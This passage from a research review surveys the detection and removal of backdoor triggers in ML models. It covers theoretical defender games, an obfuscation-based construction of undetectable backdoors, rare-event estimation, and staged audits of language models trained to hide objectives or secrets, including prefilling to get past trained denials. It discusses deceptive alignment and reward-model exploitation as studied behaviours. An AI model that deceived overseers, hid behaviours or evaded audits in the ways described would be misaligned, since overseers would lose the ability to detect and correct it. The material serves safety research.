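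Rare triggers are hard to find by testing, but in this game they are easier to defend against. The reason is that the defender can relearn the original function from random samples, which are unlikely to include the altered inputs. In the example with *d* = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the method works like this:

1. Run the given function on 200,000 random inputs. The chance that the attacker altered its output on any of them is at most 20%.
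2. From these results alone, predict the output on the input in question. A learning method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most 0.5% on random inputs, provided that all the results match *f*. The trigger is a random input too, so the same rate applies to it.
3. Repeat this with 2,000 new batches and take a majority vote. The chance that a quarter or more of the batches include an altered input is then below 1 in 20,000.
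4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

Although the defender has the code, this method uses it only to label random inputs, which black-box access would also allow.

Every method, including this one, fails when ε is too large. The attacker can take *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way, give them random labels, and flip the label of the trigger. The flipped labelling is as likely as the original, so the defender learns nothing from it.

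Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that has nearly the same guarantee without learning from samples. The defender picks a random function from the class, favouring functions that mostly agree with the given one, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. For a real network, the defender might approximate this by slightly changing the weights, which would take less computation than training new networks.

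### Defenders with limited time

The learning method above takes exponential time. In the efficient version of the game, the defender must run in polynomial time, and ε must be smaller than some inverse polynomial.

An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can produce a good approximation of any function in it from random labelled examples, whatever their distribution. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions and takes a vote as before.

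Some classes of functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn them, at least if programs can consult a huge table of coin flips. In one such class, each function reads its outputs from a different part of the table. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible *g*, and the defender wins by always accepting. In a less trivial example, Christiano and colleagues let each function have one exceptional input, which its code lists along with the output. The attacker can now insert a trigger, but the defender can read the code and check whether the given input is the exception. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table.

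This defence depends on the code listing the exception openly, which an attacker who can use any circuit doesn't have to do. Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist.

The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. Someone with the function's key can make a "punctured" key that works on every input except one. Anyone who has only the punctured key can't tell the function's output on that input from a coin flip. The attacker's original function *f* is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function. After learning *t*, the attacker writes a second program that returns a stored bit on *t*, the opposite of the correct output, and uses a key punctured at *t* to compute the output on every other input. The obfuscated version of this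 second program is *g*.

The proof that the defender can't tell *f* from *g* uses a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the correct output for *t*. This program computes the same function as *f*, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, even to someone who knows *t*. It differs from *g* only in the stored output, which is wrong in *g*. An efficient defender can't detect this difference either, because the correct output looks like a random bit to someone who has only the punctured key. So even a defender who has the code and knows the trigger does only negligibly better than guessing.

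The obstacle here is purely computational. If a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the class contains at most 2^1,000,000 functions, so its VC dimension is at most a million. With 128 input bits and a single altered input, a defender with unlimited time would lose with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻³². A defender with the original key could also win easily by computing the correct output for *t* and comparing it with the circuit's output.

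Most real programs are not obfuscated, and the theorem leaves open whether some natural class of programs can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned. Christiano and colleagues suggest one candidate, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these circuits if a certain number-theoretic assumption holds, but nobody knows whether they can be efficiently defended.

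### Looking at how the program reached its output

For decision trees, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches according to the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and *g* differs from *f* on fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender runs the given tree on the given input and rejects if the path tests 17 or more different bits.

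This rarely rejects the original tree. If a path tests 17 bits, fewer than one input in 100,000 follows it. There are at most 1,000 such paths, so a random input follows one of them less than 1% of the time.

But the altered tree needs a long path for the trigger. Suppose the trigger's path tests *j* bits in *f* and *k* bits in *g*. Any input that matches the trigger on all those bits reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so *f* and *g* disagree on it. The share of inputs that match is at least 2^−(*j*+*k*) and must be below one in 10 billion, so *j* + *k* is at least 34. The trigger is random, so *j* is at most 16 with probability above 99%. In that case *k* is at least 18, and the defender rejects.

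The defender runs one tree once, while any learning algorithm would need many examples. The length of the path depends on how the tree is written, since an equivalent tree can test additional bits that don't affect the output. In this case, white-box access therefore lets the defender detect a trigger quickly, which queries don't allow. Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it examines the mechanism that produced the output.

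It's harder to find a mechanistic defence for logical formulas. One idea is to look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but Thomas Read found a counterexample. In its four-bit version, *f* is *cd* (*c* AND *d*) and *g* is ((*a* OR *bd*)*b* OR *cd*)*c*. The two disagree only when *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0. On random inputs, every gate in *g* receives each of the four possible pairs of bits at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger. The same is true of longer versions, where the trigger can be as rare as one input in 2¹⁰⁰. Rewriting *g* as *abc* OR *cd* exposes the trigger, because *abc* (or its equivalent in a longer formula) is rarely 1. A defence might therefore need to rewrite a formula before examining it.

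### Triggers and deceptive behaviour

Christiano and colleagues study triggers partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only while subtle cues suggest it is in training. In the analogy, the distribution represents the training data, *f* is a model that always cooperates, *g* is a deceptive model, and the trigger is an input on which *g* misbehaves.

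ARC gives a reason to expect ε to be small enough for defence. If a model misbehaved on more than about one in *d* inputs, it would misbehave often enough during training for the behaviour to be corrected. This assumes the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

But in deceptive alignment, ordinary training rather than an attacker produces the model, and the model's own reasoning about its situation determines when it misbehaves. The guarantee for relearning and voting doesn't carry over, because it relies on the trigger being random. A new model trained on a deceptive model's outputs might also become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC adds that other ways of finding a more "normal" model could have the same problem, because they may favour the kind of reasoning that leads to deception.

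Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences may transfer better. If a model has an internal process for detecting that it is no longer in training, that process might be active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs. A defender who could recognise this activity wouldn't need to know which inputs cause it. But so far the main example of a mechanistic defence is for decision trees.

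The implications of the result about circuits are less clear. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. But it argues that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers understand little of how most networks work. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because its proof needs deliberate obfuscation and a secret key. An algorithm may also be able to check a network easily even if people find it hard to read.

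Developers can also record the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. The closest equivalent in the game would be the attacker's key, which makes detection easy. ARC therefore proposes variants of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, the attacker has limited computing power, or *f* must be learned from a dataset. In another variant, the attacker chooses the trigger, but it must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

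### Removing a trigger without finding it

In the game, the defender has to decide whether an input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without making that decision. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The basic idea, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo 100 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers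 and take the most common result. An error on 17 + 25 itself hardly matters, because the user almost never enters that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of *n* numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To get the output for a given input, the user picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. Because the model is accurate on most of the region, it is probably accurate at both points, and extending a straight line through their outputs gives an estimate of the correct output at the original input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median.

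This method magnifies small errors. Nearly all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so if the input is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the two points might be 0.98 and 0.99 away from it. Errors of 0.001 at these points can become an error of about 0.2 at the centre. In general, the error grows in proportion to *n*. If the noise in the true data is harmless, Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth to about *n*^0.9 by using some correctly labelled examples to estimate and subtract any bias the attacker introduced.

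For polynomials of degree *d*, the user needs *d* + 1 points on the line instead of two. The number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, and the user needs no labelled examples. Learning the polynomial from scratch takes at least on the order of *n*^*d* examples for a fixed *d*. But errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*, so the supplied model must be extremely accurate on most inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method that produces a whole clean model. It works for functions of *n* bits that are weighted sums of parities in which no nonzero weight is too small, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The user queries the supplied model to find the parities with large weights. Since the model is accurate on average, a rare trigger can barely change any weight, so the attacker can't remove a parity from the list. The user then re-estimates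 all the weights from correctly labelled examples, which leaves the attacker almost no influence on the result. For a tree that tests at most 10 of 1,024 bits, the number of steps is polynomial in *n*, while the standard method for learning from random examples takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, or 2¹⁰⁰.

All these methods need only black-box access, so an attacker gains nothing by obfuscating the model. They don't contradict the theorem about circuits, because they make different assumptions. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the original function *f* and the distribution, but the trigger is random. Here the attacker can choose the trigger, but not the distribution or the correct outputs. The defender in the game must also work out *f*'s output on the trigger, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues only guarantee an output that is accurate on average and that the attacker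 can't influence much.

The user can check a supplied model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples, but it may be impossible to check whether the correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a sum of a few parities. There is little reason to think the correct outputs are close to any of these when the task is recognising images or writing text. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models.

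### Triggers that make a small change to an input

Some triggers are slight alterations to an ordinary input. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples, a tax evader gets past a fraud detector by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". One defence is to run the model on many slightly different inputs and take the most common output. But an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's outputs on all the inputs near it.

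*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) instead replaces the supplied classifier with one whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. The user labels random inputs with the supplied classifier and learns a new classifier from them. The guarantee applies if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the supplied classifier is close to a function with few inputs near its boundary, where the label changes. For every *r*, at most a share *Kr* of inputs may lie within distance *r* of that boundary. The replacement then gives nearly the same labels as the supplied classifier, and changes of size *r* can affect its output on only a share of inputs proportional to *Kr*.

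The new classifier compares a polynomial's value with a threshold. Calculating how much a polynomial can vary near a given point is NP-hard, so Lange and colleagues add one more variable, *a*, and require that the polynomial never change faster with the input than with *a*. Its values at *a* = *r* and *a* = −*r* then bound its values for all inputs within distance *r* of that point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed this technique.

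The method is efficient only in theory. If *K* is 1 and the permitted error is 10%, the running time is roughly the number of input dimensions to the power of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an image with 784 pixels, that is about 10²⁸⁹ steps. The replacement may also be wrong on some triggers, because an altered input that was already close to the boundary may still get the label the attacker wanted.

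*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether it is safe. In the approach, as Lange and colleagues describe it, the seller claims that few inputs lie near the classifier's decision boundary. An algorithm with samples and black-box access must either reject the classifier or produce a similar one that is robust to small changes, and it must not reject if the claim is true. This works for any distribution of inputs, but with *d* input dimensions the corrected classifier is robust only to changes √*d* times smaller than the seller's claim would suggest, a factor of 28 for 784 pixels. Without assumptions about the distribution, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

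### Triggers learned from poisoned data

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker can write any function in the class. In practice, attackers may only be able to poison the training data by adding examples that teach a model to misbehave on certain inputs. Adversarial training tries to make a model robust to altered inputs. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, this training either reveals the corrupted examples or produces a classifier that withstands the backdoor.

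*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who use a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, so that they can always produce new ones. If the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the training procedure must learn the rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training can't install it.

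A secret key doesn't help such an attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, such as its standing instructions, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model can only have learned it through the labels, so the previous argument applies. In experiments with language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found that a rule based on one secret position became easier to learn at the same rate for attacker and defender. When the rule was as hard to learn as a lattice problem related to learning with errors, neither did better than chance.

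The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, manipulate the randomness used in training, or design poisoned inputs using the secret rule. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and so knows that a trigger exists. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them harder to find by using triggers that rarely occur.

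## Whether weights give better estimates of rare behaviour than sampling

An examiner who can't prove that a network never misbehaves may still be able to estimate how often it does. If a model answers a billion prompts a day, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per prompt will happen about once a day, while one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ probably won't happen in a thousand years.

### What sampling costs

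The obvious way to estimate how often a network fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. A failure of probability *p* turns up about once in 1/*p* runs. For *p* = 10⁻⁹ that is about a billion runs, and there is still a 37% chance that a billion runs will produce no failures. A single failure also gives a poor estimate. After *N* runs, the typical error is about 1/√(*Np*) of the true value, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% takes 100 billion runs.

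If we run a model far fewer times than it takes to see a rare behaviour, we will nearly always count zero cases, and we can't tell from that whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The probability also depends on where the inputs come from. A prompt that defeats a model's safety training may be extremely rare among random prompts but become common once somebody posts it online.

### Rare outputs of small language models

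*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests whether a network's internals help to estimate rare behaviour, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random strings of several kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, and asked how often it would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of input, and chose tokens that rank first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,536 runs, too few to expect the chosen token to rank first even once.

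One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model outputs a certain word exactly when three particular tokens appear in three particular positions, and each independently has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The word's probability is then 10⁻⁹. A tester who raises each token's probability to one-half will see the word in one run out of eight on average. This makes the right inputs 125 million times more common, so the tester divides one-eighth by 125 million and gets the correct probability, 10⁻⁹.

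It is hard to know which tokens to favour. Wu and Hilton estimated how much each token raises the target's score using gradients, which require the weights to compute. One version adjusts each position in the input separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs instead of looking for inputs that produce the event. Wu and Hilton's main version collects the final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

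Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by the loss *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows the average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
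| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The single guess represents ordinary sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Both approaches scored better than the guess, and importance sampling scored best. But even the best result for the four-layer model is slightly worse than the score for an estimate ten times too high. Extrapolation improved with more runs but levelled off before it matched importance sampling, so its main weakness is the assumption that the two parts are independent.

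Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that produce the event. They give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But anyone who knows what the model computes can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

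### Later experiments on the same models

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. They avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't have those probabilities. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

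They also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with random activations, keeps those that bring the target token closest to having the highest score, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If the method keeps one activation in ten each round and the target token has the highest score after nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

Without the fitted adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to overestimate. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation did better than the new method. A safety auditor might prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm usually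 does less harm than a missed failure.

The new method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and some samples may be activations that no prompt would produce. The benchmark is also noisy for the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured frequency used as its true probability has a typical error of 48%.

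The results above all concern single tokens and random strings. Parulekar and Liu describe a more realistic study by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then correct the estimate for this change, as in importance sampling. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the rate by sampling from the original model.

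### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since set itself a broader goal. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes that whenever sampling can estimate a network's average output, a "mechanistic" method should do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the method must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2¹⁰⁰, changing its estimate only for the inputs it has checked, unless it also had an explanation of why the output is always 1. This is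 extremely cautious, but it prevents a model from getting a good estimate by behaving well only when tested.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle holds that every network architecture has an estimator that can match this error for any choice of weights, if it is also given a suitable explanation. The explanation may be at most proportional in length to the list of weights, and the estimator may take at most a constant factor longer than the 1/ε² runs.

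An explanation could simply state the average. To rule this out, ARC splits the input into two parts, *c* and *x*, and asks for the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. The error only has to match that of sampling on average over *c*, but *c* has too many possible values for a short explanation to list all the answers.

A detailed explanation could far outperform sampling. ARC's example is an alarm that goes off only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million runs, while sampling the alarm directly would take about 10¹⁸.

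For rare events, though, an estimator can match sampling's squared error without learning anything about the event. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that an estimate of zero already has a tiny squared error. If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the expected squared error from 65,536 runs is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, while always answering "zero" gives 10⁻¹⁸. ARC is relying on the further hope that a method that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure to exploit.

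### A small case

Consider a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. One neuron has weights 0.6 and −0.8, and its two inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In general, the weighted sum has mean *m* = Σ*w*ᵢμᵢ and variance *s*² = Σ*w*ᵢ²σᵢ², where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the inputs' means and variances. Here *m* = 0 and *s* = 1. If the sum is Gaussian, the neuron's mean output is

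*m*Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s*φ(*m*/*s*),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The answer is φ(0), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 341,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001. Repeating the calculation for each neuron gives the mean output of the whole layer.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer Gaussian or independent. As an extreme case, suppose a second neuron in the first layer has the opposite weights, −0.6 and 0.8, so that exactly one of the two fires on any input. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs and applies a ReLU. Each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we treat them as independent, their sum has *m* = 0.798 and *s*² = 0.682, and the formula gives a mean output of 0.871. The true mean is 0.798, because the sum is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

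Accounting for the correlation between the two neurons reduces *s*² to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.824. The remaining error comes from treating the sum as Gaussian. Reducing it requires more information about the distribution, which cumulants can provide. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. The higher-order ones involve three or more variables at a time and measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian.

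### Random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned this into an algorithm for networks with many fully connected layers. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants, up to some order *K*, from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. They proved that for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and *n* neurons per layer, the best version reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

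With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. Wu and colleagues expect that wider layers would restore the advantage, but they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

They also tested their algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an internal value in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was below 30% even for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too small for that many runs to detect. It kept outperforming all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

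These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise the algorithm for hardware.

ARC's 2025 results also covered some problems outside neural networks. For example, its methods are competitive with sampling at estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. This is consistent with the hardness of Circuit-SAT, because the estimates only have to be accurate on average over random formulas and don't establish whether any particular formula has a satisfying input.

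### Trained networks

In a random network, interactions among many neurons are mostly weak, so the algorithm can ignore them. Training can make particular interactions strong, and a hidden trigger might depend on 20 neurons firing together. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10²⁹ sets of 20, so no algorithm could track them all. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need advice about which sets matter, updated after each training step. ARC compares its results for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which is still missing.

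In 2025, ARC studied a simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It found a way to summarise the trained weights in the explanation, but it could calculate the average output efficiently from that summary only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network became less random as it learned. If such training worked for large models, it could reduce the probability of a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data.

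In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while the language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have tens of millions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires explaining learned structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

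### The no-coincidence conjecture

The matching sampling principle assumes that a suitable explanation always exists. ARC bases this assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

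A random circuit would have *P* only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and the output for each ends in *n* zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of these outputs does is about *e* to the power −2ⁿ. With *n* = 10, about 1,024 of the outputs would be expected to end in *n* zeros, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have *P*. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, which fully explains why it has *P*.

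The conjecture is that there is an efficient algorithm, the verifier, that receives a circuit and an advice string and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property *P*, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does.

If the second condition covered every circuit without *P*, the advice would amount to a proof of *P*, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP. This is because, for any circuit *D*, there is a reversible circuit that leaves its last *n* bits unchanged if *D* outputs 1 on its first *n* bits, and flips them otherwise. The reversible circuit has *P* exactly when *D* never outputs 1, and theorists don't expect there to be a short proof of this for every such *D*.

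The 99% condition allows the verifier to accept plausible arguments that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, independently of those *n* bits, with no visible pattern. It then has about a 37% chance of having *P* by chance. The verifier must accept such circuits when they have *P*, but it may have no way to tell which ones do, so it may have to accept them all.

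ARC rejected an earlier version that used the property "outputs 1 on every input". A verifier could have met the conditions without an explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs.

### Explanations that exist but can't be found

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) might seem to refute the conjecture. Given an obfuscator that outputs reversible circuits, somebody could obfuscate the circuit that flips every bit. The result would still have *P*, but nobody reading it could see why.

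A short explanation would still exist, consisting of the original circuit, the obfuscator's random choices and a claim that the original flips every bit. The verifier could rerun the obfuscator with those choices, check that it produces exactly the circuit in question, and then check the claim. Random circuits would rarely pass if few of them are possible outputs of the obfuscator. Finding the explanation from the obfuscated code may be infeasible, but the conjecture requires only that it exists.

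*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that if somebody obfuscated a model's weights, an examiner's analysis of them could be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* adapts the principle for this purpose by giving a second algorithm all the random choices made during training and requiring it to produce the explanation in about the same time as training took. ARC considers doubling the cost of training a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

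The circuit *C*ₜ, which outputs 1 if a pseudorandom generator turns its input into the stored string *t*, shows what such a record could add. An efficient reader of the code can't tell whether the designer picked *t* at random or calculated it from a secret seed, but a record of how the designer chose *t* would include any seed used. Only people who can observe the training have access to such a record, so this approach offers much less to an outside examiner who receives only the finished weights.

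### Objections

One objection to the no-coincidence conjecture is that unlikely things sometimes happen for no reason. Hilton replies that the principle allows for this. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Only coincidences far beyond what such counting predicts need a reason. Hilton also says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if *P* turned out not to be rare among random reversible circuits.

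Another difficulty is that a counterexample may be impossible to recognise, because anyone who could show that a particular circuit has *P* would seem to have found an explanation. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, replies that a disproof needn't exhibit a circuit, since it could show that every verifier must miss some circuit with *P*. Neyman adds that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with *P* had very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence because large circuits have far more room to hide structure. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* by chance.

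*ARC's research agenda*, a critical review, argues that much of what a language model learns has no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and no analysis of the network's structure could derive that fact. According to the review, ARC avoids the problem by studying small networks on formal tasks.

The principle allows for such facts because the explanation could include them, as it may be about as long as the list of weights. ARC also accepts that some things have to come from data, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It is willing to learn about the world from samples, since the world hasn't been optimised to look good to an examiner, and objects only to judging the model from samples. But its methods so far assume inputs from a simple, fully specified distribution, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has spent very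 little time on real data.

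## Whether access to internals has helped auditors of language models

Researchers have tried the estimation methods above only on small networks. For larger language models, the evidence comes mostly from staged audits. Researchers train a model to have a hidden property, give it to auditors who don't know what the property is, and see which kinds of access help the auditors find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model they audited exploited the biases of a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and concealed this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the behaviour. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the audit's techniques included sparse autoencoders,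 which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

Four teams with different access are too few to show how much the weights, the activations and the training data each contributed. Three successes out of four are compatible with any underlying success rate from about 19% to 99%. Later experiments have mostly used AI agents as auditors. Unlike a human team, an agent can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer.

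### Getting past a trained denial

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. Another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what it says. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, saw one exchange and the output of one tool before guessing the secret.

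The most effective tools did not require access to the model's internals. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a similar technique, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. With these tools, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from a middle layer to see which words they make most likely. For these two secrets, auditors using either tool did better than an auditor who saw only the exchange, but worse than one using prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. No tool of either kind worked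 well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. In ordinary conversations, where the answers depended on the secret, the white-box tools helped in most cases.

Prefilling counts as black-box access because a language model's function accepts any sequence of tokens, including one that breaks off halfway through an answer. But a chat interface may not allow such input, so an auditor who can only chat with a model may have less than the full query access that theorists assume. Part of the apparent advantage of having the weights may be the freedom to run the model on any text.

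Sheshadri and colleagues compared far more tools and models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

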